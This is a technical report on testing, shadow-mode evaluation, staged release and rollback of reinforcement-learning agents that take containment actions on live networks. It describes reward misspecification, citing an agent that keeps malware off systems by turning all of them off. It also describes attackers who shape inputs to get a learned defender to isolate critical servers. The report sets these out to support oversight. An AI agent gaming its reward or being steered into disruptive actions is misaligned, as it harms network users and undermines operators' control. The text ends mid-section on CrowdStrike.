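# Monitoring and Fallback for Reinforcement Learning Agents That Control Live Security Systems

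## What a learned defender does and how it can go wrong

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software to respond to attacks on a computer network without waiting for a person's instruction. The response is usually a containment action, which restricts a computer, an account or a connection, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or suspending a login. Security teams have long automated some of these actions with hand-written rules. Researchers now also use reinforcement learning (RL) to train software to choose among them. In RL, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that score well.

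Operators hand control to an agent because it is fast, and an intruder can get from a first foothold to stolen data in minutes. But a wrong containment, one taken against something harmless, stops somebody's work, and an agent that acts every few seconds can make many of these mistakes before anyone notices. Operators therefore have to test the agent, limit it, watch it, and keep a fallback ready for when it stops. The fallback can be fixed rules, a safe action, no action, or a person who takes over.

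Nearly all the evidence on learned defenders comes from simulators and cyber ranges, which are isolated networks of real or virtual machines where people test attacks and defences. The evidence from production networks mostly concerns other kinds of automated security.

### A running example

In an invented example, a company has 40 computers, or hosts: 36 office machines and four servers for mail, payroll, a customer database and backups. Every 30 seconds a defending program, the agent, reads the company's security alerts, then waits, isolates one host from the network, or shuts one host down. It therefore has 81 possible choices at each step.

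At each step, the agent receives an *observation*, which here is the number of new alerts on each host and whether the host is running, isolated or off. It then chooses an *action*, and a scoring program returns a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network.

Designers write the reward by hand. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 practitioners, describes a typical scheme that gives −2 when an attacker compromises a host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Suppose the invented company's reward subtracts 2 points for every step in which an attacker controls a host, 0.5 for every step a host spends isolated and 1 for every step it spends switched off. If isolation stops the harm, isolating a suspicious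 host gives a better expected reward once the chance of a real compromise passes one in four, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. At that threshold, three out of four isolated hosts are healthy, and the policy is still optimal under the reward as written.

Training raises the total reward over time, not just the next reward. The usual total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and one step every 30 seconds, a loss 50 minutes ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a loss a day ahead counts for practically nothing. That matters because, as Hicks and colleagues point out, some attackers hold access to a network for months or years before they use it.

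The most important fact for the agent is whether an attacker controls a given host, but it receives only alerts. This is called partial observability, and it is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of hidden states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards, and the probabilities linking each hidden state to what the agent observes. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models incident response this way, with the defender inferring attack progress from noisy and incomplete signals. In the example, an intruder or the nightly backup could produce the same dozen alerts on the backup server. A memory of earlier observations helps the agent tell them apart. Some simulators hide the problem by giving the agent what Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations,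 such as a flag on every compromised host, which no real monitoring tool can supply.

The invented agent resembles published ones. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender that polls a test network of eight hosts every five seconds. It can isolate a host, reboot it, monitor it more closely, plant a decoy or wait.

An RL agent learns by trial and error, and many standard algorithms need millions of interactions. At one decision every 30 seconds, a million decisions would take the company almost a year, and the early ones would be close to random. So researchers usually train the agent in a simulator and freeze its policy before using it. An agent can also keep learning after release, but Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* that this makes assurance, trust and security much harder.

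### Small policies and language-model agents

People now use "RL agent" for two different kinds of software. Most research on learned response concerns small policies trained for a single task. A 2023 roadmap by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) describes the winning entry in the second CAGE challenge, a public competition in which defenders protect a simulated network of 13 computers. The entry used 20,938 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, at a time when the largest AI models were approaching a trillion. It considered 36 of the 158 available actions.

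A learned policy contains only what it acquired in training. Hicks and colleagues consider this an advantage because attackers often exploit designers' assumptions about a system. It is also a reason to ask whether a task needs RL. Mavroudis and colleagues recommend plain rules wherever an expert can write down the steps, and simpler learning methods where a single action is enough. RL is worth using when nobody has an accurate model of the environment and the defender has to plan several actions in sequence.

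The other kind of defender starts from a large language model, trained on text and then by RL to carry out tasks with software tools. It can take in a written description of a host that did not exist during its training. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system designed to work around two weaknesses of such models. The login records of a company with tens of thousands of hosts do not fit into a language model's input, and a containment action proposed in free-form text may not match the layout of the network. In this system, a small policy picks the next step of an investigation, a language model writes the explanation, and a person has to approve any change to the network.

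Findings about an agent's surroundings should mostly carry over between small neural networks and language-model agents. False alerts, a badly written reward and a broken connection can mislead either kind, and a limit enforced by separate software works on both. Findings about a policy's internals carry over less well. A fixed list of hosts handicaps a small neural network but hardly affects a model that reads text, while inventing facts is a language-model problem. Performance figures don't carry over, so a score from a 13-computer simulation is no evidence of how well a language-model agent would perform.

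### Five ways to fail

Networks change constantly, and a small policy may be unable to adapt. The example's neural network has inputs and outputs for 40 hosts. If the company buys a forty-first, the policy has no input for its alerts and no output to isolate it. CSET and CETaS found in 2023 that it was unclear how to add or remove devices, because the neural network's shape fixes their number before training. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, have since trained one agent in the CAGE simulator that could defend networks of different layouts and sizes without retraining. They turned each computer network into a graph, compressed it to a summary of constant size and paired that with a constant set of actions.

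The biggest change a policy faces may come on its first day of deployment, when it leaves its simulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite a 66% success rate for policies that earlier researchers trained in one simulator and then ran on the matching emulator, which uses real software on virtual machines. Simulators tend to leave out login delays, actions that only partly work, and dependencies between services.

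Harmless activity causes trouble even when nothing has changed. Vallabhaneni and colleagues estimate that a typical security team receives 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day, the vast majority of them false. Du and Kiekintveld trace one intrusion through their emulated network and show how closely harmless and malicious activity can overlap. An administrator's scripted health check produced a port scan that looked exactly like an attacker's reconnaissance. A backup job opened a remote session on the same server as the intruder, at the same time. While the intruder was copying the database out, the company's web server was sending it legitimate queries. A defender could mistakenly isolate the administrator's machine or dismiss the intruder as a noisy administrator. Training without simulated users makes the first error more likely, since disrupting normal traffic has no consequences in the simulator.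 People seem to handle false positives better. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that every automated agent they tested on a Swedish cyber range was worse at this than the human operators.

The reward can also be wrong. CSET and CETaS use the standard example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it can achieve by turning them all off. Real cases are likely to be less dramatic. The invented company's reward subtracts 0.5 points per step for any isolated host, whether it is a spare laptop or the payroll server on payday. If the correct penalty for a host is 1.5, the agent should wait to isolate it until a compromise is 75% likely, but it will still act at 25%. Its training score won't reveal the error, because the score is calculated with the same wrong penalty.

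One remedy is to measure the burden on the operator separately from the security reward. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) does this in a simulator by setting separate limits per episode on downtime from reinstalling machines, responses to false positives (at most 10) and firewall changes, which in a real company need approval and leave an audit trail. A policy passes only if it stays within all three limits, however high its security reward. The limits are stress-test values for that simulator, and a real operator would have to set its own.

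Unlike a faulty disk, an attacker adapts, but most training environments use attackers with a fixed strategy. Hicks and colleagues expect policies trained against simple or predictable attackers to be brittle. The right response can also depend on who is attacking. Du and Kiekintveld scripted two intruders, one that withdraws at the first sign of a decoy and one that continues if the target looks valuable. A decoy is enough to drive off the first, but the defender has to contain the second quickly, even though its observations may be identical in both cases. Their study did not cover attackers who retrain against the defender or attacks on the learned model itself.

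Those omissions matter because a learned defender is also a new target. A skilled attacker can shape an AI system's inputs to cause a particular wrong decision. Suppose an intruder at the invented company discovers that a burst of failed logins gets a host isolated. The intruder can then aim failed logins at the payroll server so that the agent takes it offline. Mavroudis and colleagues note that a policy which always answers the same input in the same way is open to such probing, and suggest rotating policies or adding some randomness. Randomness, however, makes the agent harder to test and its mistakes harder to reproduce.

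Finally, the software around the policy can fail even when the policy works correctly. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let a university computing cluster spread their system's components across different machines, but the cluster did not route ordinary traffic between them. The user interface loaded normally but showed empty responses from the policy, alerts went undelivered, and the database was unreachable. They call the failure "catastrophic" and "silent", and fixed it by putting everything on one machine. If the same fault cut off the alert feed at the invented company, every host would report zero alerts and the agent would wait, just as it would on a quiet night. Commands can also fail. An isolation may take longer than 30 seconds or never take effect, and unless the next observation reports the result, the agent carries on as though the host were contained.

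### How far deployment has got

CSET and CETaS interviewed 23 experts and reviewed thousands of publications for their 2023 roadmap, and concluded that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. They expected deployment to be years away. Drawing on the interviews, they also listed what a fieldable system must do: cope with new threats and with networks that differ from its training environment, log its decisions for later review, show operators what is going on, let them redirect or terminate it, and resist theft and tampering.

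As of December 2026, there is no known public record of a production network in which an RL policy chooses the response to attacks, though a vendor could be running one inside a product without describing it. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), which covers sorting alerts rather than responding to them, describes existing RL work in security as confined to simulations or deployments on a single architecture. The intrusion-response study it cites ran on emulated infrastructure. Automated containment in general is already in production use, and Microsoft Defender's version has been working on customers' networks for years.

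The field's vocabulary makes progress look further along than it is. Du and Kiekintveld train their defender in an "operational network", but state at once that they mean an emulated one, without real attackers or users. *CSLE* (2026) presents a platform for experiments under "realistic operating conditions" that uses digital twins, which are working virtual copies of a network. SENTINEL-RL's "live deployment" ran on a university cluster with a recorded dataset. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory went further and moved an agent from a simulator to a test system of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay a report of "some success" there, after a good deal of engineering.

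In July 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposed Cyber Shield, a national capability in which "red" AI agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" ones would defend them, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists six functions, including detecting and containing intruders and automatically blocking known malicious domains. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* adds that automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, that fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not, and that the NCSC gave no timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, had earlier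 spoken of a capability that would be operational within five years. The NCSC hopes to work with frontier AI companies, which suggests language-model agents more than small policies. Cyber Shield is still a plan, so it provides no evidence of how either kind of agent behaves on a live network.

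## Testing a policy before it gets live control

An operator can test a trained policy in four settings before giving it live control. A simulator is fast and cheap, and the tester knows exactly what the attacker did. A cyber range is slower but runs real software. Replaying the operator's logs tests the policy on real user activity and real alerts. In shadow mode, the policy runs on live data while a program records its choices without carrying them out. The last two settings use data from the operator's real network, but the policy's actions have no effect in either.

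In any setting, the tester needs a minimum standard, usually the do-nothing baseline, which is the harm that results when nobody takes any defensive action. This baseline is easy to beat in most simulators, but in a large cyber-range trial in Sweden, none of the automated defenders beat it against one of the two attackers.

### Simulator tests

Simulators let researchers repeat a test many times. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained 25 policies for each setup they compared and ran every policy through 1,000 episodes, each a complete simulated attack. They needed 25 because the same RL training program can produce a much better or worse policy when started from a different random seed. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep RL for security and found that 38 did not discuss repeated training runs.

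A simulator also keeps a true record of which hosts the attacker controls, so testers can measure the defence without relying on the reward. The reward can omit brief compromises because many simulators have the attacker and defender take turns within a step and calculate the reward at the end. If the attacker takes a third host and the defender immediately cleans it, the reward reflects only two compromised hosts. Bates and colleagues use the larger count, three.

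A policy trained in a turn-based simulation can come to depend on the order of moves, but real attackers don't take turns. McFadden and colleagues tested this on the 13-computer CAGE network, where a perfect defence scores zero. With the network and the attacker's strategy unchanged, a policy trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did.

Changing the attacker lowered scores even more. A policy trained against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Training against both attackers improved the second score to −79.2 but worsened the first to −40.2. An operator should therefore ask for scores against attackers and timings that the developers left out of training.

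Simulators are also the only practical place to compare reward designs, since each design requires training a new set of policies. Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards, which subtract points for every disruptive action to make a policy careful, with much simpler ones, such as +1 for every step in which no host is compromised. In an abstract simulator with networks of 2 to 50 hosts, policies trained with the detailed reward left an average of 6.2 hosts compromised, compared with 2.0 for a simple reward of +1 when no host was compromised and −1 when all of them were. The gap was much smaller in the CAGE simulator, where policies averaged 1.29 compromised hosts with the best simple reward and 1.41 with the standard one. Policies trained with the simple reward also restored machines less often, although it contained no penalty for restoring them.

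The CAGE results of Bates and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that simple rewards give safer policies. The attacker disrupted the critical operational server 0.28 times per episode under the simple reward and 0.03 times under the standard one. In the worst 5% of cases, the simple-reward policies averaged 3.11 compromised hosts and the standard ones 2.02. But the attacker gained administrator rights on machines in the operational subnet far less often under the simple reward, 0.33 times per episode against 8.12. Which policy is safer depends on whether the operator cares most about the critical server. Testers can't decide this from a single average, and Hicks and colleagues recommend that they also report which hosts the attacker reached, how often, and where in the network the defender acted.

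### The gap between simulator and network

A policy can pass all these tests and still fail on a real network. Hicks and colleagues describe two gaps that can cause this. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated computers, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from the way designers represent a network as observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of the company's network would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap. The turn-order result is a modelling failure, because a real network has no turns for a policy to rely on.

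Action timing is another example. In Du and Kiekintveld's measurements on their emulated network, isolating a host took less than a second and rebooting one took two to six seconds. Their defender acts every five seconds, so some reboots were still running when it had to choose its next action. A simulator in which every action takes one step would not have shown this overlap.

There is little evidence on how well agents transfer to new networks. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull tested their agent for networks of varying layout on the same five simulated segments it had trained on, four with up to 16 hosts and one with up to 48. It scored −2,048, compared with −2,773 for policies trained separately for each segment and −6,650 for doing nothing. These scores don't show how the agent would perform on a new layout or outside the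 simulator.

Random actions scored −5,150 in the same test, well above the score for doing nothing, partly because the random defender could take harmless actions such as planting decoys. Still, when random actions beat inaction, the tester should check whether the simulator penalises disruption too lightly.

### The Swedish cyber-range trial

Nyberg and colleagues tested policies on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets, with mail, payroll, file and database servers and 16 office machines. The realistic networks in the earlier studies they reviewed all had fewer than ten hosts. An automated attack tool called Lore attacked for two hours, roughly the time it needed to reach its goals unopposed. Every 30 seconds the defender received any new security alerts and could shut a host down, block its traffic to other subnets, or wait.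 In some episodes, simulated employees exchanged email, opened files and used remote desktops.

Lore had two settings. "Guided" took the fastest path to the payroll server and ignored everything else. "Exploratory" chose targets more randomly and had more techniques available.

The researchers compared four automated defenders over 134 episodes, about 30 for each. One did nothing, and another followed a fixed rule and contained anything that showed signs of attack. The other two were learned policies, trained on two million steps in a simulator that modelled the same network with variations. One trained on accurate alerts, while the other trained with 1% rates of both false and missed alerts. Five people with log analysis experience also did the task, three against Guided and two against Exploratory, always with simulated employees present.

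The cost at each step was

cost = Σ (C + I) over compromised hosts + Σ D over contained hosts

C and I are ratings from 1 to 5 for how much the host's confidentiality and integrity matter. D is the host's availability rating, on the same scale, if the defender has shut the host down, and half that rating if the defender has only blocked its traffic. The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps.

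An office machine has ratings of 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The penalty per step is therefore 7 for a compromise, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for a block. Blocking one healthy office machine for the full two hours (240 steps) adds up to a penalty of 600, about a fifth of the total damage that Guided did when unopposed. The defenders had no command for lifting a block, so the penalty for an early mistaken block continued until the end.

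Other researchers set these penalties very differently. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added an isolation action to the CAGE simulator with a penalty of 0.2 for an office machine, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational server. Office machines have the lowest penalty there, but on the Swedish range they share the highest availability rating with the payroll server. A policy trained on one set of penalties could behave badly under the other.

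These are the average costs with simulated employees present. The last column divides the cost of the defence by the attack cost it avoided.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total | Defence cost per point of attack cost avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Do nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | – |
| Guided | Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 5.7 |
| Guided | Policy, accurate alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 8.1 |
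| Guided | Policy, 1% alert errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3.4 |
| Guided | People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory | Do nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | – |
| Exploratory | Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1.1 |
| Exploratory | Policy, accurate alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1.4 |
| Exploratory | Policy, 1% alert errors | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 0.7 |
| Exploratory | People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 0.1 |

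Every automated defender reduced the damage from the attack, but most did more harm by disrupting the network than they prevented. Against the Guided attacker, the better learned policy prevented 2,883 − 1,655 = 1,228 points of attack damage but caused 4,157 points of disruption, or about 3.4 points for each point prevented. A company would have to weight compromise relative to downtime at least 3.4 times as heavily as this scoring does before the policy was worth running against that attacker. Against the Exploratory attacker, which does much more damage when left alone, the same policy caused only 0.7 points of disruption for each point of damage prevented and did better than no defense.

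Nyberg and colleagues put the increase needed against Guided at roughly 30%. The ratio in their table is close to that without simulated employees, at about 1.25, but far from it with them, at 3.4. Their formula for reweighting the costs also reverses the weights they describe in their explanation, so the table is more reliable.

The two learned policies differed only in whether their training included alert errors, and including them more than halved the total cost against Guided. The simulator was still too easy. When the researchers ran the range with no attacker, they measured a 1.7% chance of a false alert per step for each type of attack sign, and 3.3% with simulated employees. The policy trained on accurate alerts did worse than the fixed rule in all four combinations of attacker and employees. The paper's abstract credits the RL agents in general with beating that rule, but only the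 one trained with alert errors did.

People did best overall because they contained so little. Against the Guided attacker, they allowed more damage than any active automated defender did, and their total was slightly above the total for doing nothing. That group had only three people, with individual totals of 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497, so the difference means little.

Other figures are also uncertain, because the 134 episodes were spread over four defenders, two attackers, and employees present or absent, which left about eight for each combination. The better policy's 8,597 against Exploratory has a standard deviation of 4,745, so some episodes probably went worse than doing nothing. Every episode also began with an attack under way, which favors active defenders. On a company network most hours contain no attack, so doing nothing is harmless and any containment only does harm.

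The range also exposed faults that a simulator would probably have hidden. Some containment commands never ran because an event queue was full, but the software treated them as successful. The first version of the blocking action also cut the host off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. Simulated employees switched machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

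For several rounds, a fault kept Lore from attacking properly, but the team was running only active defenders and credited them with stopping it. They noticed the fault when the do-nothing defender also did very well. From then on, they began each day by running Lore unopposed to check that its attacks still worked.

### Training inside the range

The Swedish policies trained only in a simulator before being tested on the range. Du and Kiekintveld avoided that switch by training their defender, FOE-Dreamer, in an emulated network from the start. They ran eight copies of their eight-host network in parallel for three days. At one decision every five seconds, that allows at most about 415,000 decisions, whereas standard methods often need millions. FOE-Dreamer compensates by learning a model that predicts how the network will respond, then training on the model's predictions.

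It ended with an average loss of 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. Doing nothing lost 178 and 285, a set of expert-inspired rules lost 138 and 88, and the better of two standard RL methods lost 102 and 76. Doing nothing was therefore easy to beat here. Du and Kiekintveld report only total losses, without separating the attacker's damage from the disruption to users, so a break-even point like the Swedish one can't be calculated.

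The result is good evidence that training in emulation is practical. It is weaker evidence of how the policy would perform elsewhere, because the test used the same two scripted attackers as the training. During training, the testbed also revealed the attacker's actual moves so that the defender could learn to predict them, which a production network could not do. Resetting the network after an episode meant restoring eight machines from saved copies, but a working company's network can't be reset at all.

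Du and Kiekintveld also describe behaviors that the average results don't show. Against the bolder attacker, the policy sometimes used both its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved on. Against the cautious one, it sometimes isolated a host, rebooted it to restore it, and isolated it again before it had identified the attacker. They don't say how often either happened. An operator would want those counts before release, because repeated isolation and reboots would be maddening for whoever was using the machine.

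### Replaying logs

The operator's logs record the activity of its own users, which simulators and ranges lack, and replaying them takes few resources. The invented company could feed six months of recorded alerts to its new policy and list every host the policy would have isolated. That would reveal crashes, alert formats the policy can't read, and how many isolations it would order in a normal week. If the company is confident that a given week contained no intruder, it can count every isolation in that week as a wrong containment. A real company can only assume there was no intruder, whereas Nyberg and colleagues could be sure when they measured their false-alert rates because they had switched the attacker off.

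Replaying a recorded log stops being a realistic test as soon as the policy acts. Nyberg and colleagues published their recordings as *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate*. Their software can run on saved data, but they note that actions then have no effect. If the policy isolates the mail server at 10:00, the log still shows the server sending and receiving at 10:01, because nobody isolated it when the log was recorded. From then on, the policy is reacting to a network in which its commands seem to fail.

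*Off-policy evaluation* tries to get round this by using recorded decisions to estimate how a different policy would have scored. The theory comes from general RL research, and its main uses have been in recommendation and advertising, but the mathematics applies to security logs too. Its basic tool is importance sampling. For single decisions the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

where n is the number of logged decisions, x is what the defender observed, a is the action it took and r is the reward that followed. μ(a|x) is the probability that the old decision-maker would take that action on that observation, and π(a|x) is the same probability for the new policy. If analysts used to isolate a host in half of all cases of a certain kind, and the new policy would do so in three quarters, each logged isolation counts 1.5 times and each logged decision to wait counts half.

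A containment policy makes many decisions in a row (one of the Swedish episodes had 240 steps), so the method has to multiply the ratios for all of them. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the variance of this product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make the logged choice at each of 20 steps, that episode gets a weight of 2²⁰, or more than a million. A few unusual episodes then largely determine the estimate.

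More data reduces that problem. It does nothing about actions that the old decision-maker never took. Suppose the company has always used a fixed playbook that never isolates the payroll server. When a certain alert appears there, the playbook waits. One time in ten the alert is real and costs 2 points, so waiting costs 0.2 on average. The new policy would isolate the server 90% of the time, at a cost of 0.5, and wait the other 10%. Its true average is

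0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.47

which is more than twice as bad as the playbook. But every logged decision is a wait, with a weight of 0.1 / 1, so the estimate is 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. The new policy looks ten times better than the playbook because the logs contain no example of the action that makes it worse.

*RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives a general formula for this error. The estimate omits any reward the new policy would earn from behaviour that is not in the logs. When rewards are mostly penalties, as they usually are in network defence, this omission makes a policy look better. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the logs contain only actions that the new policy would never take. The estimate is then exactly zero, which is a perfect score for the invented company.

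Other versions of the method have the same limitation. One avoids the long product of ratios by comparing how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, but *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) shows that it also can't recover the contribution of an action missing from the logs without extra assumptions. Partial fixes exist, but according to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), several recent ones can't handle logs from a decision-maker that never varies, or actions that are entirely new. Both limits matter here because a security playbook never varies, and an operator may well be adopting RL to do things the playbook can't.

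Logs can't reliably show how a new policy's actions would turn out if nothing similar has been tried before. Recommender systems avoid this problem by adding some randomness to what they show people, as *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes. A bad film suggestion does little harm, but a security team that did the same would sometimes isolate a healthy server, or leave a suspicious one connected, just to collect data. The team might accept random choices for minor actions, such as extra logging on one host. For the rest, it is sensible to count how many of the new policy's containment actions have no close precedent in the logs and treat those as untested, however good the policy's estimated performance is.

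### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy runs on the live feed instead of old logs. Microsoft's audit mode for automated security rules is similar. Because the policy has to keep up with the real network, shadow mode can reveal problems that are hidden in a tidy archive, such as late alerts, a sensor that stops reporting, or a laptop that joined the network that morning. Analysts can also judge each proposed containment while they still remember what was happening.

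But the test still doesn't reveal the results of the policy's own choices. If the policy would have isolated a host and nobody did, the record doesn't show whether isolation would have stopped the intruder or what it would have broken. The second and third steps of the policy's plan are as unreliable as in a replay. If an analyst contained the host first, the record doesn't show whether the policy would have acted in time on its own.

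Real attacks are also rare, so a shadow trial mainly measures wrong containments, and even those take a long time to measure. Suppose the invented company's policy proposes no wrong containments for a month. If such mistakes occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as three a month, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one every two months would take six months without a wrong containment, and the company would have to start again whenever it retrained the policy.

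None of the studies above ran a learned policy in shadow mode on a production network. As a next step, Dudman and Bull recommend having their agent advise human operators on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system. That would test whether people find the advice useful, which silent recording can't do. However, operators who see a recommendation may follow it, and their decisions would then no longer be an independent check on the policy. A company could first record the policy's recommendations silently, then show them to operators later. Learning what the policy's actions do to the real network would still require a staged release, in which the policy controls a small part of that network.

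## Releasing a policy in stages and rolling back a bad version

In a staged release, a new policy controls a few hosts at first, and the operator gradually extends its control while checking the results. If the new version causes problems, the operator rolls back by returning control to the previous one. No RL policy is publicly known to be defending a production network, so the procedure below adapts ordinary software practice. The evidence for it comes from production failures at two security companies, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

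### The release procedure

The operator should treat the neural network, its input format, the alert mappings and the decision thresholds as a single numbered version, and release or withdraw them together. The invented company's neural network expects numbers in fixed positions, and a separate table maps each security product's alerts to those positions. If a supplier renames an alert and the new name isn't in the table, the policy no longer receives alerts about one kind of attack, even though the neural network hasn't changed.

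The invented company might begin with four office machines that belong to IT staff, who will notice a wrong isolation quickly and can repair their own computers. It could then move to 12 office machines, to all 36, and finally to the servers one at a time, with payroll last. The previous policy would keep control of every host outside the current group, and a simple separate program would discard any command the new policy sent to those hosts. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a similar order for software releases, starting with employees' traffic and then adding growing percentages of customers, free users first.

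Splitting control this way is harder for a policy than for most software. The new policy may have learned to isolate an office machine and then the mail server, but in the first stage it controls only one of them. The two policies also share a network, so when one isolates a machine, it changes the alerts the other receives. Good results on four machines are therefore only partial evidence of how the new policy will perform on 40, and each expansion tests it again.

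Before the release starts, the company should write down what will stop it. Cloudflare requires this of every team that releases software. The team defines the measurements that indicate success or failure, the rollout plan, and the steps to take if the release fails. The release system rolls back automatically when a stage fails. The invented company might stop the release after any command aimed outside the group, any isolation that the network doesn't confirm within a minute, two wrong containments in a week, or five containments in an hour. Agreeing on these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

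A real attack could also produce five containments in an hour, and withdrawing the defender then would be dangerous. The company can check for this if it keeps the previous version running on live data in shadow mode. If both versions would isolate the same five machines, an attack is more likely. If only the new one would, the first thing to check is a fault in the new version.

Running the previous version also keeps it ready to take over. A policy with a memory of earlier observations would otherwise start with an empty memory in the middle of an incident. And an archived policy can stop working without anyone noticing, for example because the company has since changed its alert format.

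### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose analysts review every containment action in a stage and find none that was wrong. If each action has the same independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of n correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 1%, the company needs about 300 reviewed actions without a mistake, which takes 150 days at two actions a day. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on medical trials, gives a more general formula. By that formula, 99% confidence requires about 460 actions, or 230 days.

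A single mistake in the first 300 actions raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the company needs roughly 470 actions in total to bring it back under 1%. Even a good policy with a true error rate of 0.1% has a one-in-four chance of at least one wrong containment in 300 actions.

The rate of two actions a day is for the whole network. If the actions are spread evenly, a policy that controls four of the 40 hosts takes one action every five days and would need more than four years to take 300. The company can't wait that long to widen the release. A security vendor with a thousand such customers could collect 300 actions in a few hours, but the result would only apply to networks similar to those customers'.

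The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/n bound and cautions that a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly and for how long people looked. If the company's analysts catch only half of all wrong containments, 300 clean reviews support a bound of 2% rather than 1%. Analysts could easily miss some, because an owner who is on holiday won't report an isolated laptop. The actions also may not be independent, since ten isolations caused by one nightly backup job are closer to one observation than to ten.

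A staged release provides much less evidence about rare actions. If the policy isolates a server once a month, 150 days will include about five isolations. Even if all five are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for isolations is 45%, and collecting 300 would take 25 years. The policy's overall error rate could be under 1% while the company still knows almost nothing about whether to trust it with the payroll server. That evidence can't justify letting the policy take such actions freely, so the company needs to restrict them or require a person's approval. The company can also deliberately isolate a server at a quiet time to see what breaks, though this wouldn't show whether the policy would choose the right moment.

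Staged release is much better at catching badly broken versions. If half of a version's containments are wrong, five reviewed containments have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. If a version crashes every host that receives it, releasing it to one host is enough to reveal the problem.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and blocks attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), at the time of the failure the company released new versions of the program first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small data files describing new attack techniques, which skipped these stages so that the company could respond to new threats quickly.

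At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a data file that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the definition for this type of file, which listed 21 inputs, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

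CrowdStrike had tested this type of file, but all 12 automated test cases also accepted any value for the twenty-first input. The program that checked each file before release assumed that 21 inputs would arrive. CrowdStrike also relied on the success of four earlier files of the same type, but these weren't fair tests because none of them used the missing input. Even four successes in fair tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the formula above.

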